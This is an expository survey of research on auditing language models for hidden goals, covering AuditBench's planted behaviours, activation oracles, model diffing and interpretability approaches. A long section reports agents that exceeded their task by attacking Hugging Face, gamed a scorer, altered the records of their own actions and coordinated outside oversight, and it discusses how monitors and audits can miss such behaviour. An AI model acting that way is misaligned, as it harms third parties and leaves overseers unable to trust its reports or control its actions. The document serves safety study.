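The dispute matters most for a widely noticed result about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. In their view, the survey reveals values that are missing from the model's direct answers. Possibly, neither the survey nor the direct question reveals a fixed value.

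The calculation can also turn a mild preference between countries into a large ratio when utility rises slowly with the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving $N$ lives in a country is $a\ln(N)+b$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each country. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 for two countries and $b$ is 0.23 higher for the second. With the variances from the earlier example, the model would choose one life in the second country over one in the first only 59% of the time. But it would take ten lives in the first country to match the utility of one in the second, because $0.1\ln(10)=0.23$.

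Fitted utilities also depend on the character a model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to each set of choices. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. So the survey might describe only the assistant character that the model plays by default, and training that changes this character could change the preferences too.

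All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides newer evidence that a stated preference can have an internal counterpart: "BUT" became more prominent after they made the model choose an outcome it had rejected. However, Claude too was only answering questions about outcomes. In a stronger test, researchers would give a model the means to bring about an outcome it says it prefers, put an obstacle in the way, and see whether changing the internal representation of its preference changes what it tries to do.

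## Tests on models with planted behaviours

An auditor examining a new model doesn't know whether it has hidden behaviours or what they might be, so nobody can check the auditor's tools against a known answer. When researchers plant a behaviour in a model through training, they know what the tools should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with planted behaviours and compared how much different tools help an investigator identify them.

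### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third writes code that works only on the tests it was given and presents it as a complete solution.

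Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour in the assistant.

Many of the models then described their behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Some models only imitated answers from which another model had removed any confession. Others also received the original confessions as negative examples, which made them confess even less often. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against confession gives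 the 56 models.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in each experiment it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses. It succeeds if a separate model judges that any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

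| Extra tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The model continues many unfinished texts | 58.0% |
| The model writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| The model continues many answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

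The three best tools only vary the prompt. For each, an extra language model writes 20 or 100 different inputs, and the investigator sees all the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Having the model write the user's messages was especially useful for finding the behaviour involving Anthropic researchers. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated staff from different companies. With the milder training against confession, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. None of the tools for examining the model's internal workings helped find this behaviour.

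The averages combine groups of models with very different results. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%.

### Tools that look inside the model

Five of the tools use the target model's activations. Two of these give the investigator lists drawn from 50 general prompts. One lists the labels of active sparse autoencoder components, and the other lists words from the logit lens, the simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. Two others steer the model and show the steered answer beside the normal one. Their steering vectors come from the difference between honest and deceptive answers, or between answers that begin with a confession and answers that begin normally.

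The fifth tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question for the copy, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and put a placeholder in front of it. Early in the copy's computation, they add the activation $v$ from the model under study to the copy's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

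$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$, its length is 5. An activation $v = (0, 0.1)$ is scaled up to the same length, which gives $(0, 5)$, and adding this to $h$ gives $(3, 9)$. The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples. These include questions about the instructions the model was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came before or after the activation. All the activations come from the original model, but the researchers use the oracle on versions of it that have had further training.

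In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to state one from the activations on the person's name. Its answers were correct about 14% of the time for the open models.

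Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't say when they are unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that some answers are too vague to be proved wrong, and that an oracle can reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. Such an answer may reveal nothing that a reader of the text couldn't work out. The tests with secret words and fictional people guard against this, because their answers appear nowhere in the text.

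On AuditBench, the tools that use a model's internals helped most with the easiest group, the models trained on documents and then on answers without confessions. The investigator's success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five tools. Activation oracles and steering with the confession vector were the most effective, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

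One of these behaviours was scepticism about specific laws on AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. The autoencoder's labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of governments, so the investigator asked about AI policy until it saw the pattern. But with two of the tools that vary prompts, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs without access to activations.

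The advantage disappeared on harder models. For those trained on conversations and then on answers without confessions, the success rate stayed at about 34%. For models that had also received confessions as negative examples, the tools that look inside the model lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 percentage points after training on documents and 3.8 after training on conversations. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

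### Why accurate evidence did not become a right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output separately by asking a model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator.

For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a clue to anyone who knows the behaviour, but the investigator didn't know it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same difficulty arises with tools that don't look inside the model. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

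An auditor has to think of the right hypothesis among a great many, unlike the researchers who looked for plans in Sokoban and chess networks. Accurate labels narrow the choice only a little.

A tool can also lead an investigator away from methods that work. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Another tool let the investigator write a text for the model to continue, but in two thirds of runs the investigator never used it.

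The benchmark measures how well a tool works with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

Another approach is to have the model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 600 copies of one model different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. When attached to AuditBench models it had not been trained on, the add-on raised the investigator's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or steers activations. These figures come from the benchmark's first edition, before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected some of its models.

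Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on with an open copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to get high scores from flawed reward models. In answers to 100 general questions, the model mentioned 16 of the 52 biases it had learned about, compared with 2 without the add-on. It never said that it was trying to get high scores, the aim that connected these biases, so an auditor could have learned that the model tends to put chocolate in recipes without learning the reason.

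AuditBench is similarly limited as a test of whether investigators can find goals. Flattery and made-up citations are dispositions rather than goals, and the investigator gets full marks for describing them. A few of the behaviours, such as steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached, are closer to standing goals. But the benchmark doesn't test whether the models would pursue these outcomes by other means if their usual approach failed.

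### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model a short period of narrow training. Behaviours that developers don't intend arise from long training on many kinds of data. If narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, success in detecting planted behaviours would be weak evidence that a method can detect unintended ones.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by using seven training techniques to plant the same three harmless behaviours across 61 models. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the amount of training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily tools found a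 behaviour were therefore unlikely to come from its strength alone.

Six of the techniques further train a finished model on documents, example conversations or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh repeats one stage of the model's original training, with part of the data changed so that the preferred answers show the planted behaviour. This is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise.

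They also trained 96 models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The answers came from models that already had the behaviour or were instructed to show it.

| How the model got the behaviour | Average success with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven training techniques | 41.1% |
| Changed data in the original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained to have the behaviour | 16.3% |

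When the researchers used oracles or steering, the models from the changed training stage were among the hardest to read in every family. With the logit lens, the preference for Italian food was an exception. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that data written to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style that leaves its own traces, and that distilled models lack these traces because they are trained on another model's ordinary answers.

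Other results were less consistent. Mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder for oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The ranking of training techniques by how easily oracles found the behaviour also changed with the behaviour and the original model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation is probably not just luck, but the researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

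All these models have only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to much larger ones. The study still gives good reason to doubt any success rate measured on models made in only one way. AuditBench varies the training, but in all its models the behaviour was added after the original training had finished.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model in other ways. In one earlier collection, the models reached only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. They also compared 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had made, and found that the logit lens revealed more about the behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A more natural model can therefore be easier to read with the logit lens, even though more natural training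 often makes behaviours harder to find.

The first version of AuditBench had a similar defect. Some training examples contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, and several models learned to invent replies from the user. An investigator who reported this behaviour would have been right about the model, but the benchmark would have marked the guess as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained those models and repeated their experiments.

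### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually have a copy of a model from before its latest training. Comparing that copy with the current model can show what the training changed, which is a narrower question than what the model does in general. The comparison may also reveal a tendency that is the same for every input, which probes and sparse autoencoders can miss.

Minder and colleagues had earlier subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and interpreted the average difference. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores the two models give each possible next token, so it needs no access to activations.

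Suppose both models read the unfinished sentence "The train leaves for". These are invented scores for three possible next words.

| Next word | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| Paris | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| chocolate | −2.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |

The fine-tuned model would still almost never write "chocolate" here, so someone who read only its answers would notice nothing. But the score for "chocolate" has risen the most. Kocher and colleagues suggest comparing the models at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At every position they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then list the tokens they recorded most often.

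This method found more relevant words than the earlier one, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text about the planted subject. On the open copy of the reward-model pleaser, the list included words connected to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several forms of "AI" were near the top, which hints at the theme the biases share. With Spanish texts, the method found words for colours, which match a bias about answers in Spanish.

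As with the Jacobian lens, a word on this list shows an auditor where to look but not what the model does. The list also depends on which texts the researchers use, since the bias about colours appeared only with texts in Spanish or in several languages.

Having the earlier version of a model makes an audit easier, as Szablewski and colleagues found with oracles and the logit lens, but the results still depend on how the model was trained. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference between the two versions' parameters. The method made large gains over the baseline on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly any on those trained on conversations.

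A comparison can also find real differences unrelated to the planted behaviour. In one case in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), researchers had trained a model to make a hidden assumption about the user's gender. The comparison showed that the fine-tuned model was more repetitive and explained things less clearly. Both were side effects of the training, and the assumption rarely showed up in the 1,000 prompts used. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) likewise treats false positives as a substantial concern in this kind of audit.

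Comparing two versions of a model also can't reveal a tendency they share. If the model acquired a goal during its main training, a comparison with last month's version wouldn't reveal it, because that version would have the same goal. Szablewski and colleagues add that many of the most advanced models have no natural version to compare against.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, then runs an audit that finds nothing. The audit has a 58% chance of finding a behaviour if there is one, the same as the best tool on AuditBench, and never reports one that isn't there.

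Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden behaviour. The audit finds 58 of these and misses 42. The other 900 have nothing to find, so they pass. That makes 942 clean results, of which 42 are wrong:

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.042}{0.942} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The audit has cut the risk by more than half, which is useful but well short of showing that the model is safe. The 58% hit rate may also be too optimistic for a model whose behaviour nobody planted. If the hit rate is 31%, as it was for the same tool on models trained on conversations, the remaining risk is 7.1%. In the hardest group, the average hit rate over all tools was 22.2%, which would leave a risk of 8.0%, so the auditor would learn very little from finding nothing.

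Repeating the audit may not help much either. If each audit missed behaviours independently, a second clean result would lower the chance from 4.5% to 1.9%. But an investigator tends to find or miss the same behaviours each time. With chat alone, the investigator identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely identified the one that favours Anthropic researchers. If a second audit misses exactly the same behaviours as the first, the chance stays at 4.5%.

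AuditBench provides no evidence for the assumption that there are no false alarms. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the investigator must always give ten guesses, so it can never conclude that a model has none. Even a successful run usually contains several wrong guesses. On a real model, someone would have to check all ten without knowing whether any of them was right.

Suppose the audit also reports a behaviour in 20% of models that have none. It would then raise 180 false alarms among the 900 clean models, alongside the 58 correct reports, so a report would be right only 24% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model had a hidden behaviour would be 5.5%, slightly higher than before.

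Shenoy and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of this kind. When they applied their add-on to two models trained to conceal some of their abilities, 33.0% of the answers described such concealment, compared with 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models, which had not learned to conceal abilities. The 15.8% figure is a rate for single answers rather than whole audits, and the AuditBench models all had some other planted behaviour, so it doesn't show how often an audit would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

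Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did include models without the behaviour in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but adjust only a small share of the parameters available for training. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. This method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, which ten ways of prompting for the behaviours had failed to do.

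Kane and colleagues also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, claim to have run code that it never ran, but none that make it recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. Adjusting 5% of the model's parameters produced the false claims about code at 64% of the strength that adjusting all of them did. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. These results are encouraging because they don't depend on a planted behaviour. However, the method can only test suspicions that an auditor already has, and Kane and colleagues haven't yet tried it in a realistic audit.

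## The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had to explain behaviour that nobody had planted in its agents. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and within a week they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and gained access to parts of its internal systems. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

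### How the investigators worked

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned about the agents' motives in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

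The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts. Each records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. They also had the contents of the main message board and could usually trace a message to its author. For 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages, they found the exact point at which an agent wrote the message. They could therefore compare what an agent told the others with its reasoning at the time.

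Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, and then read selected passages themselves. Their understanding of the incident changed as they got more data. On their first two visits they had fewer than 300 transcripts, which by OpenAI's estimate covered about 30% of the agents' activity. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully altered some of the records.

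### From stealing answers to fooling the scorer

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and reported that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and one had confirmed the method against a real flag. The attack on Hugging Face began about two days later.

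The agents could already produce a flag, but they had concluded from a paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the named weakness. Many had also concluded that their own task couldn't be solved using that weakness. They kept going because they needed to make the scorer accept the flag, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

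Some agents even avoided looking at their own answer, or flag, because they thought an agent would be disqualified if the flag appeared in its record too early. Some also warned newcomers not to look at theirs. This caution is hard to reconcile with a plan to steal answers. It's also better evidence than a stated motive, because it affected what the agents did.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. An observer who knew only how the test worked would have struggled to explain why they carried on. Their written reasoning showed what they believed about their environment, which made it possible to infer a goal from their behaviour.

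The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
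| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software named in the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have had both of the first two motives, so the counts alone don't show which mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for around 60 agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30. If 16 of those 60 were mainly looking for solutions or records, the order would reverse. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they note that some agents may have wanted records of other runs in order to learn about the scorer. They conclude only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. This ranking is less certain than the finding that the agents could already produce the flags.

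Although OpenAI read drafts of the investigators' report, its own technical report, published the same day in August, still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. It also describes attempts to hide cheating from automated graders, which fits the investigators' account better.

### What the agents wanted from the attack

Learning about the scorer looks like a sub-goal, since the agents wanted the information to help them pass. One agent that assigned work to many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in its task. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. By contrast, the maze agent that Arghal and colleagues studied sometimes fetched a key even when there was no door to open.

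For many agents, though, "learning about the scorer" may be too precise a description. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, in the general hope of finding something useful. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined quickly.

The evidence is strongest that the agents aimed to pass the test. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the agents turned to each other mainly when they couldn't pass in the intended way. They then tried to change the task, the record of the run and the scoring. One agent prepared an experiment that would have given the others information about the scorer, but abandoned it because it judged the risk of failing its own task too high.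 We would expect this behavior from agents that pursue one outcome by different means.

The agents pursued a passing score rather than the task as OpenAI had set it. Their instructions limited them to the named weakness, and they put great effort into getting around this restriction. But the instructions also said that other approaches would fail, so the test gave them a reason to care about how they were scored.

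### Helping other agents at a cost

Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents were inclined to help one another. Agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Some ran experiments whose results would arrive only after they had submitted their own answers and stopped running. These agents couldn't use the results themselves, so the experiments are the best evidence that helping was more than a way to pass their own tasks.

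Other sacrifices are less convincing. Many volunteers believed they had already been disqualified and thought they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others came under pressure from the agents that had recruited them, and one reasoned that it should obey the collective.

Training could also explain why the agents helped each other. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit spread to improvised channels. The agents may also have treated each other's messages as instructions. They could therefore have been pursuing a goal, following a trained habit or responding to requests. We could learn more by checking whether an agent would give up a good chance of passing to help another that hadn't asked.

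### Whether any of these aims is a standing goal

We need evidence from more than one task to show that an agent has a standing goal, and OpenAI's review of training provides some. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface didn't allow, so it took control of parts of the computer that it wasn't supposed to use. Cheating of this kind and unauthorised probing of computer systems both became more common during the training that contributed to the research model.

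The agents therefore carried tendencies from task to task. These might come from a standing goal of getting high scores, or from a habit of trying forbidden routes whenever the permitted one is blocked. The agents' concern with fooling the scorer favours the first explanation, but a habit that had often earned rewards could produce much of the same behaviour.

The tendency also depended on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This doesn't rule out a standing goal, because an instruction can override one, but it shows that the behaviour in July is a poor guide to what the same model would do elsewhere.

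The investigators' agreement with OpenAI left out the questions that bear most directly on standing goals, so the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, search their training data, and test the effect of training without parts of it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

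### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, so it matters whether these reflect the agents' actual motives. One reason to trust them is that the agents wrote openly about breaking rules. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that decided it was allowed. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made soon after the incident, that the models may not even have considered their work cheating.

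A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The agent that proposed the email then dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

The agents also showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although many wanted to alter the record of their actions. The investigators aren't sure why. They suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on them.

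But honest reasoning can be incomplete. The internal readings of Claude, for example, sometimes showed a conflict that its written answer left out. An agent might join an attack mainly because hundreds of others had joined, and then write a reason about the scorer. Many agents gave vague reasons, which is consistent with this.

An experimenter could test the stated motive by rerunning the agents and telling them that the scorer will accept any correct flag. If they attacked Hugging Face only to pass, they should now submit their flags and stop. If they still attack, they must have another motive, such as helping agents that haven't finished.

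Written reasoning may be more reliable for catching an attack than for explaining one, since a monitor only has to detect that an agent is planning to break in. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

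### Altered records and an unreliable assistant

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what the agent had done. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and agents that explained why they wanted to alter records said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The alterations affected the record of actions, not the written reasoning, so they do limited damage to the evidence about motives. But the search missed some alterations that the investigators found in other ways, and more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. The transcripts also omit a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the message board.

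The investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol for help is a greater concern. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was malicious. The model had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them.

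They worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look too charitable and their coordination too impressive. Such a bias would matter most for the claim that agents wanted to help each other, because that claim depends on interpreting their reasoning. The messages on the board also show that the agents could already produce the flags, so the bias would matter less for that claim.

Wijk and colleagues worked from messages and transcripts, and OpenAI describes reviewing written reasoning, actions and outputs. Neither account of the agents' motives uses readings of the models' activations. Such readings might have shown whether agents were representing the scorer when they joined the attack, or whether concepts such as "reward" were also active during unrelated tasks. As with Claude, though, active concepts alone wouldn't establish that the agents had a particular goal.

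## What this means for methods that look for goals

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents wrote but could not see what happened inside the models. How much more they could have learned by looking inside depends on how comprehensible large networks are, and interpretability researchers work from different assumptions about that. Some want a complete account of how a network works, while others settle for partial tools that help with a particular problem. Others train networks to be easier to interpret, or have AI systems do the interpreting.

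### Complete accounts and partial tools

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for complete accounts of how models work. He compares the work to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the cause, or use a debugger to inspect what the program is doing, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to help most when a model's outward behaviour fits two explanations, such as that it is cooperating or only pretending to. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

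Researchers can measure progress towards this aim by, for example, writing an explanation of when a component is active, replacing its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures Gao and his colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker measures. Gao sees room for progress in the zero scores, but they also show how far away a complete account is.

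Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on that aim in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and others, describes a shift to proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which resemble problems they expect later. For example, finding a planted goal in a blind audit is a proxy for finding one that arose on its own. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, and tries complicated ones only if those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

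One critic worries in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this approach will select methods that beat those ignoring a model's internals, rather than methods that produce understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven work but recommends setting a time limit and checking the result on a proxy task at the end. That seems a sensible way to run a project, though the value of the check depends on how closely the proxy task resembles the real problem.

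A commenter on Gao's post argues that the ambitious view has a problem too, because no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. If a good but uncertain argument is enough, the ambitious view starts to look like the pragmatic one.

An investigator can show that an agent is seeking access to a server by finding just enough of the mechanism to support that claim, but showing that the agent has no hidden goal requires ruling out everything else. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, where a circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. Such a circuit could still be in the 70% that the team did not examine.

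Defenders of the ambitious view also point out that partial tools may become less reliable with use. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, they may get an honest model or one whose deception the probe can't detect. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade in this way, and would give developers a better chance of correcting the cause of the deception. This is a good reason to keep some people working on complete accounts, but nobody yet has an account complete enough to test whether it would be harder to evade.

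### Networks trained to be readable

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight (a parameter that connects two units) is nonzero, so each unit interacts with many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero.

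They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's performance at a set level. They removed a unit by fixing its activation at its average value. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they instead removed the circuit and kept everything else, the model did badly at the task.

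One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. It has 12 nodes (the points where units read, process or write information) and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

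Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15, then two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, and the model correctly closes both lists. But if the inner list grows until there are 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, then found it in the whole model and even in ordinary models of similar ability.

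This is impressive evidence that they understood the circuit, because the prediction was surprising and could have been wrong. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and at a given size, sparser weights make a model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

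Later work suggests that the benefit goes beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The sparse models are still small, though.

Sparse networks might also help people read ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. They suggest building such a pair for a narrow subject, such as deception or goal-seeking, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

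That would be the most direct use of the method here, but Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in model can produce the same outputs as the original by different means. If investigators found a goal in the sparse model, they could use the bridges to test for it in the ordinary one. They would learn much less from finding no goal, because the ordinary model could have a goal that the sparse model lacks.

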